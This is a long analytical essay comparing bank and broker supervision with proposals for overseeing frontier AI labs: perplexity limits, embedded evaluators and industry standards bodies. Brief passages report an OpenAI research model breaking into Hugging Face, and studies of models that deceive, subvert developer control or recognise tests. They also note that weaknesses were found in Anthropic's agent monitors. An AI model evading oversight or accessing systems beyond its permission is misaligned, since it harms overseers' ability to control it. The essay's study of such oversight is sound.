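overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), published by METR, log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November, so if the faster pace continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 two or three months later.

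Under Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is useful here because it keeps falling as models improve, even after they get nearly every question on a benchmark right and the benchmark can no longer measure progress. Researchers can also measure loss early, before the later stages of training, which may bring other risks.

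### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures he used. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, and it combines results from many benchmarks.

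| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Three Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also expects companies to distort the measurement, even without meaning to cheat. They could change how training winds down, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model has learned. Each of these makes the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To score worse on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

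His other objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. When a training task rewards the wrong thing, heavy optimisation can make a model's bad behaviour worse. Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models found less misaligned behaviour in those with stronger pretraining. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. He also accepts OpenAI's counterargument that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

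### Whether a limit spoils the measurement

Kaplan's first objection resembles what happened at UBS, where the danger grew in positions that the bank's measure counted as zero. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tries to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would miss, by comparing 19 models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, the capability score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. If that ratio of 52 per cent carried over to closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which might still be worthwhile. Ivanov is unsure it would carry over, since companies under a limit would put more effort into everything else.

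The second objection is closer to the case of JPMorgan's spreadsheet, except that a company could deliberately raise its reported loss and still have a working product. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare between companies because, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on the test data and on how a company splits text into tokens. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, and Anthropic's published figures, which run from 0.313 down to 0.225, are on a different scale.

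Perplexity also lacks two features that made value at risk useful despite its faults. First, value at risk is an amount of money, so a manager can compare it with the bank's capital. Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of 0.70, or how much harm they could do. Second, a bank finds out every evening whether its losses exceeded its value at risk. Even with 250 of these observations a year, supervisors struggled to tell a good model from a bad one. An AI company has no daily result that could show that a perplexity limit was in the wrong place, so the first real test of the limit might be an accident.

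AI law already relies on a number that is losing its meaning. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training to decide which models count as frontier models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced models, just as companies were turning to other methods. In December 2026 an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable in the world, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. There is no sign that Anthropic was trying to avoid the law. Better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given level of ability. The company has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower.

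Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also argues for tracking how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Several measures are harder to distort than one, but companies would argue about which should stop a training run, and a company that wanted to continue could usually find one that looked fine.

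It also matters who does the measuring. The 1996 rules let banks calculate the number that set their own capital requirements, and Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's tests on its own data. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could run every developer's models on the same secret text, which would make the results comparable and some of the tricks harder. This test would still miss whatever a model learned from reinforcement learning, so the evaluators would have to test the finished model as well.

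## Bank examiners and the checking of banks' models

US federal agencies assign a dedicated team of examiners to each of the largest banks, traditionally with desks in the bank's offices. The examiners look at figures such as value at risk and judge whether the bank's managers understand the risks behind the figures. In the autumn of 2026 AI companies began to copy the practice of having outsiders work inside the firms they check, though without the law that supports it in banking.

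### How examiners supervise a large bank

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share the work of examining banks. Their examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and question its staff. They read the papers that go to the bank's risk committee, check loan files to see how carefully staff vetted borrowers, and compare the bank's methods with those of similar banks.

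Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) why rules alone are not enough. Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing the way an environmental agency can measure a factory's smoke, so regulators set minimums for things they can measure, such as capital. A bank can meet the minimum while defeating its purpose. International rules once required banks to hold capital against a promise to lend only if it lasted more than a year, so banks wrote many promises that lasted just under a year. They obeyed the rule while carrying more risk than its writers had intended, and it took supervisors with access to the banks to notice.

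Examiners write up a problem as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must correct on an agreed timetable, or as a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. They also rate the bank, usually once a year, from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can require it to get approval for new directors.

Most of what examiners tell a bank is not legally binding, but the bank knows they can act against it if it ignores them. For a long time their formal remedies, such as closing the bank, were often too drastic to use. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies the power to remove a bank's officers and to order the bank to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it added fines. An agency can also hold up a merger, which Tarullo thinks makes banks noticeably more diligent. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it repaired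 its controls, a restriction that lasted seven years.

Formal orders are usually public, but ratings and ordinary findings are confidential, and banks are not allowed to publish their own. Depositors who learned that examiners distrusted a bank might withdraw their money and cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent. Outsiders therefore rarely see supervision at work until a bank has collapsed and an inspector general investigates.

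This secrecy makes it hard to tell how well supervision works. A 2020 study by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared banks of the same size that received different amounts of supervision. Each regional Federal Reserve Bank gives most attention to the largest banks in its district, so a bank near the top of its district gets more supervision than a bank of the same size in a district with many larger banks. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and they grew just as fast. This is fairly good evidence that supervision reduces ordinary risk, though it is less informative about rare disasters.

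### One credit model under the 2011 guidance

Banks use hundreds of models, and examiners cannot rebuild each one. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check their own models. It covered model risk, whether the harm comes from a model that is wrong or from a sound model used for the wrong purpose.

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the probability p that a customer will default on a $10,000 loan. The bank earns $600 if the customer repays and loses $6,000 if the customer defaults, so lending pays when

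(1 − p) × $600 > p × $6,000

which means p must be below one in eleven, or about 9.1 per cent. The bank decides to refuse anyone above 9 per cent.

The bank first lists the model in an inventory, with its owner, purpose, data and known limits. If the small-business department later wants to use it, the entry shows that the developers designed it for personal loans. The developers must also document their choices. One weakness is that their data cover only people the bank lent to, so the model has learned nothing directly from the applicants the bank turned away.

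Validators who did not build the model then try to find what is wrong with it. They check the reasoning, rerun the calculations and compare the results with those of a simpler model. The developers used data from years of low unemployment, so the validators test the model on loans from 2008 to 2010. It predicts that 4 per cent of those borrowers would default, but 7 per cent did. The validators approve the model on condition that the bank compares its predictions with actual defaults every quarter.

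A year later the bank has made 10,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 4 per cent. It expected 400 defaults and has 520. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would usually move the total by only about 20 either way. The true margin is wider because a downturn hits many borrowers at once, but the model now looks too optimistic, with defaults 30 per cent higher than it predicted.

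The loans have still earned about $2.6 million, compared with an expected $3.4 million. But if the error is the same for everyone, customers whom the model scores at 8 per cent are defaulting at 10.4 per cent, and the bank loses an average of $86 on each. The cut-off should then fall to about 7 per cent. The head of lending may not welcome this, because it would mean turning away customers and perhaps missing a sales target.

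SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge" of banks' models. The people who question a model must be skilled enough to find its faults, have no stake in the answer, and have enough standing to force a change. A brilliant statistician does not meet the last condition if the head of lending can ignore her memo. A bank can also review a model without challenging it much. JPMorgan's faulty value-at-risk spreadsheet passed the bank's internal model review in January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared.

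### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of the year, those it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value. The capital rules did not require the bank to count this loss, which was nearly as large as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion.

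The bank's model showed that it was taking more interest-rate risk than its internal limits allowed. In April 2022, managers dealt with this by changing an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure the following year.

A simplified example shows how much that assumption matters. A bank holds $100 million of bonds, which lose $6 million in value if interest rates rise by one percentage point. It also has $92 million of low-interest deposits, which become more valuable to the bank when rates rise because replacing them would cost more. If the model assumes that the deposits stay for three years, that gain is about $2.8 million and the net loss is $3.2 million. If it assumes five years, the gain is $4.6 million and the net loss is $1.4 million, less than half as much, although the bank owns the same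 bonds.

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. In August 2022 they lowered the bank's rating for governance and began preparing an agreement that would commit it to fixing its problems. They had not completed the agreement when the bank failed seven months later. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

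Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting and to avoid burdening banks. The delay made the remedy more expensive. In 2021 the bank could have bought shorter bonds at little cost. By November 2022 interest rates had risen steeply, and selling the long bonds would have turned a paper loss into a real one.

Tarullo warns against condemning all supervision because of this failure and two others that spring, but he thinks their causes are general. Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks, so supervisors have no clear standard to enforce, and almost anyone can blame them after a failure. Senior officials cannot easily tell whether an examiner is doing good work, because they would need to know the bank as well as the examiner does. They respond by standardising procedures, which can discourage examiners from using their judgement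 and burden banks with trivial demands.

Tarullo expects serious lapses to recur even under officials who believe in strict supervision. Such officials are not in charge now, and the Federal Reserve said in October 2025 that it would cut its supervisory staff by 30 per cent. Tarullo thinks the best hope of improvement may eventually be to give examiners their own AI tools.

### Generative AI and the 2026 guidance

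On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. They left out generative AI and AI agents because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that new technology might need a different approach. For now she expects banks to rely on their other risk-management practices. This fits her wider policy of concentrating supervision on material financial risks, the kind that cause banks to fail.

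The old method fits these systems badly. Suppose the bank in the loan example replaces its clerks with a chain of five AI agents. One reads the applicant's payslips, another checks them against bank statements, a third runs the credit model, a fourth makes the decision, and a fifth writes to the customer. If each agent is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). Errors may also compound, since an agent that receives a wrong income figure has little basis for rejecting it.

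The validators could not inspect the reasoning behind the system as they did with the credit model, because an outside developer built it and keeps the training data secret. The developer may also update it without asking the bank. Many tasks have no equivalent of a loan default, so the bank never gets a clear result to compare the output with.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit but objects to removing it without a replacement. Examiners must still ask whether a bank is safe and sound, so they will want to know how it tests its AI agents and who challenges the results. The article suggests that a bank should be able to name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

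That view is persuasive for most of the old method. A bank can keep an inventory of agents, limit what each may do, and give an independent person the power to switch one off. It can also test the chain as a whole. If validators check 300 randomly chosen loan decisions and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. They would have to repeat the test after every significant update, and it would reveal little about rare but disastrous errors. Those limits are a reason to restrict what an agent can do without human approval, and the agencies could have included such a restriction in the guidance.

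### METR's staff at Anthropic

Dario Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the summer's agent incidents, had started work. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some would help attackers or competitors, so trusted outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees have equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools,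 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

Evaluators working inside an AI company have already found problems that the company had missed. Earlier in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

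The redaction terms had their first large test on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

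Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes its research faster would help any rival. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. The terms are better than those for an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text (METR 2026).

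### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI chose several organisations and gave them narrower tasks. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an examiner's.

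Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

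This restriction would seriously handicap a bank examiner. A company's staff often know about a problem before any document records it, and the company has the least reason to confirm their most damaging statements.

Transluce has the shortest stay, six weeks from early December, to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

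The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised on 12 September. Mowshowitz still welcomes them, because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

### Power without publicity, publicity without power

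| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Set by law | Granted by the company; similar to an employee's | Granted by the company for agreed topics |
| Funding | Largely compulsory fees or deposit-insurance premiums from banks | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
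| Power to compel changes | Orders, fines, removal of managers | None | None; Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
| Secrecy | Ratings and ordinary findings are confidential | Company can require redactions | Company can seek redactions; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Publication | Formal orders, and reviews after costly failures | METR publishes its conclusions | Assessors publish reports and can explain the limits on their work |

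AI evaluators seem less financially dependent on the companies they check than bank examiners, whose work is funded by bank fees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. But a bank must pay its fees even if it dislikes an examiner, while AI evaluators, like METR's incident investigators, work only when a company invites them. Banks have sometimes switched to a regulator they preferred, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, but an AI company has far more freedom to choose who checks it.

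This is the main complaint in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the company socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote. They include no veto, which partly answers the charge, but the point about authority still stands.

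Publishing their findings gives AI evaluators some influence that bank examiners lack. Publication is also less dangerous in AI than in banking, because a critical report will not make an AI company suddenly collapse. That also means it puts less pressure on the company. A depositor who reads that a bank is unsound has a strong reason to withdraw their money, but a customer who reads that a model sometimes deceives its developers may keep using it, because the harm would probably fall on someone else.

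In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had full access and legal powers, but their findings had too little effect because nobody enforced them in time. Only a law can give AI evaluators the examiners' powers, but Anthropic and OpenAI could now set a deadline for fixing each serious problem the evaluators find, and let the evaluators announce publicly when a company misses one.

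## FINRA and the self-regulation of stockbrokers

Most of the inspectors who visit American stockbrokers work for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the brokers fund, whereas bank examiners work for public agencies. FINRA oversees about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 people, and several of the 2026 proposals for overseeing frontier AI are modelled on it.

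### From the 1934 act to FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate the stock market after the crash of 1929. Stock exchanges already had rules for their members, and the act let them keep enforcing those rules under SEC supervision. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", ready for use but preferably unused (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

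The exchanges had no control over the thousands of dealers who traded shares by telephone. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these dealers to form associations under SEC oversight, and in 1939 they registered the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

Joining the NASD was voluntary, but the Maloney Act of 1938 let it stop its members from offering outsiders better terms than they gave the public. For example, if a member sells new shares to the public at $10 and to other members at $9.50, another member can resell them at $10 and keep 50 cents a share, but a non-member pays $10 and makes nothing. Most firms that wanted to sell new shares therefore joined. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public. In 2007 the NASD merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that policed the exchange's member firms, and the combined body took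 the name FINRA.

### What gives FINRA its force

Suppose a FINRA examiner suspects that a broker is trading a retired customer's shares needlessly to earn commissions. FINRA can demand the firm's records and question the broker, and it can bar anyone who refuses to cooperate. A panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two industry members, then hears the case and can fine the broker or bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can reduce or cancel the penalty but cannot increase it.

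FINRA must also file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which normally asks for public comment before approving or rejecting it. Since 1975 the SEC has been able to rewrite the rules itself.

FINRA's power over brokers depends on the law that bars non-members from the business. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect a $1 million fine from a firm it had already expelled. Fines work on people who want to remain brokers, but FINRA has little power over anyone else.

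Compulsory fees also pay for frequent inspections. FINRA's chief executive told Congress in 2012 that officials had examined more than half of brokerage firms in the previous year, but only about 8 per cent of investment advisers, whom the SEC inspected using its own limited budget. The difference is large, though he had a reason to stress it because he was arguing for the power to oversee advisers too.

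### The pricing of Nasdaq shares

The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. A dealer quotes one price for buying a share and a higher price for selling it, and earns the gap. In 1994, when prices moved in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in an odd number of eighths. The gap in those shares was therefore almost always at least 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sold them at $20 lost $250, twice what a gap of one eighth would have cost.

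Dealers in several of the best-known shares dropped the practice almost as soon as newspapers reported the study. The SEC's investigation, published in 1996, found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured colleagues who undercut it. The NASD had had evidence of the convention since 1990 but had not investigated it properly. It agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years, and it separated its policing from the running of the market. Brokerage firms later paid about $1 billion to settle customers' claims.

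The NASD had missed or chosen to ignore an abuse that enriched its most important members. Two academics exposed it, and a government agency with the power to demand documents established what had happened. An industry body without such an agency overseeing it would probably have carried on as before.

### Madoff and repeat offenders

Bernard Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq and had served on the NASD's board. In December 2008 he admitted to a fraud in which customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. The NASD and then FINRA had examined his brokerage regularly. FINRA pointed out that the fraud took place in his investment-advice business, which it had no power to police. But its own review found that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

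The Madoff case is weaker evidence against self-regulation than it first appears, because the SEC, the government regulator, also missed the fraud. The SEC had authority over Madoff's advice business and had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992.

The best-measured evidence concerns ordinary misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied about a decade of FINRA's public records and found that roughly 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's penalty. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

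FINRA evidently leaves many risky people in the business. Nobody can say whether a government agency would have removed more, because no comparable group of brokers has worked under one. The study was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories.

### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026, Google proposed a FINRA-style body that, Thomas reports, it called a "FARO". Hassabis set out the fullest public version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

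Under his plan, a new Standards Body, overseen by the federal government, would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. The developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also test whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards.

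The companies would help write the first tests, which the body would update perhaps every quarter. Later it would build its own secret tests, so developers could not train their models to pass them. Industry would supply most of the money, because Hassabis thinks the body must pay for first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Foreign models and models with downloadable weights could fall under the same rules, but weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

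Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready, or what result would count as a failure. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over its model two days before launch and still take part. A June executive order had already directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a similar framework for early access, also of up to 30 days. De Mooy (2026) criticised that framework as secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

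A review tied to a model's release also comes late. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was a research model in an internal test, and Hassabis's plan would not have required anyone outside the company to examine it by then. As with Madoff's advice business, the danger was in a part of the firm that inspectors had no duty to examine.

### From the Treasury's plan to a private one

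Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would vet AI models and report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). AI companies wanted predictable treatment after the government's sudden interventions in June, and Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. Both industries would have helped set the standards. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

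The White House drafted an executive order. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Zuckerberg disliked that idea too and reportedly advised the president against it, as Gold (2026) noted in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

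By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight and that nobody had set out the new body's enforcement powers.

李 describes four planned tasks for the authority: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, working out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certifying independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this. It had not settled the membership either. Meta and many open-source developers were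 not expected to face the first round of evaluations.

### The White House Accord

Five days after news of that plan broke, the three companies joined Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in signing the White House Accord. Each signatory promised technical controls on its models, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor and oversight by its board. The accord set no dates. The year-end deadline for the team and auditor and the January deadline for minimum standards were not set until December.

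The companies also agreed to announce a timetable for the technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post. This addresses the kind of break-in that OpenAI and others disclosed over the summer. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's side of the talks, is now director of national intelligence but used to run the SEC, so he knows FINRA well.

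*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation. The accord so far lacks the common rulebook that made the NASD more than a collection of firms. Each company writes its own minimum standards and picks its own auditor, so a company could meet every deadline with lax standards and a lenient auditor. That may explain why Meta could sign the accord while its head opposed a standards body. Washington was considering giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

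### Paying for your own inspector

Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to companies that pay for ratings of their own bonds. Investors used to pay the rating agencies. Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in a 2012 study that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The official inquiry into the financial crisis reported that Moody's had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

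Brokers cannot take their fees to a rival of FINRA, whereas an issuer that expects a poor rating from one agency can try another. A single compulsory body therefore avoids most of the pressure to be lenient with the firms that pay it, but the industry can still influence its board. To limit that influence, FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, though Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest.

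A regulator with very few members has a harder time staying independent. FINRA can expel one of its 3,300 firms and lose little fee income. If three AI companies paid equal shares, expelling one would cost the authority a third of its income. Nguyen and colleagues propose using only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and spending the industry's money on shared testing equipment. That would protect the standards from industry pressure, but might not protect the people who apply them.

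The auditors promised in the accord resemble the rating agencies more than FINRA does, because each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, even though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from strict entry requirements.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests one remedy. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, instead of letting each factory hire its own auditor. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The Standards Authority could do the same with the auditors it certifies.

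### Secrecy and measurement

A body that tests every leading AI model before release would hold a lot of information that spies and criminals want. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, and that an AI evaluator would quickly produce one. If the evaluator shared too little, the public could not judge its work. If it avoided sensitive tests, the country might learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary.

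FINRA's critics already think it is too secretive. The Washington Examiner once argued for abolishing such bodies as opaque and unaccountable, but its *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends one for AI because federal rulemaking is so slow. A reasonable compromise would keep the test methods and dangerous details secret while publishing each verdict and penalty. The public record has to be complete, though. Honigsberg and Jacob found in 2021 that brokers who had persuaded FINRA's arbitrators to erase complaints were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later.

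Measurement is harder to fix. A broker who trades too often leaves a list of trades that anyone can count, but Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that a certificate may not describe a system its developer keeps changing. Hassabis's quarterly updates and secret tests would help with ageing benchmarks, but they would not establish what score is safe. A compulsory test with an arbitrary pass mark could delay harmless models and reassure people about dangerous ones. This is a good argument for his voluntary first stage, provided somebody outside the companies judges when it should end.

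### Legitimacy and the protection of incumbents

Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects to the whole approach. She wants elected government to oversee AI development, with workers and civil society taking part. A Standards Authority could become very good at detecting when AI models help with bioweapons and still have no reason to consider jobs or privacy. Steele (2026), in the Roosevelt Institute's *Financial Crises Teach Us*, takes a milder view, concluding from the history of finance that self-regulation can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The Nasdaq case supports him, because the NASD did useful everyday work but needed the SEC when its leading members' interests were at stake.

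Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to resist accepting an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks other countries may accept an independent body more easily than one that the US government runs alone. Both could be right, since they are comparing such a body with different alternatives.

A standards body could also protect the companies that founded it from competition. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Standards Authority would shut open-source developers out of writing the rules. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would cover start-ups only until they begin to catch up, which is when an incumbent would most like to slow them down. In *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner who favours the FINRA model, wants Congress to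 include strong protections against cartels.

Antitrust law already gives some protection, but it also weakens a purely private body. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut off an outside dealer's telephone lines without a hearing, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the court let the exchange fix commissions, because the SEC supervised them. A Standards Authority could probably publish testing standards safely. But if it organised a boycott of a company that ignored them, or the joint slowdown that Hassabis envisages, it would run a serious legal risk unless the government had authorised and supervised the action.

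### The constitutional limits

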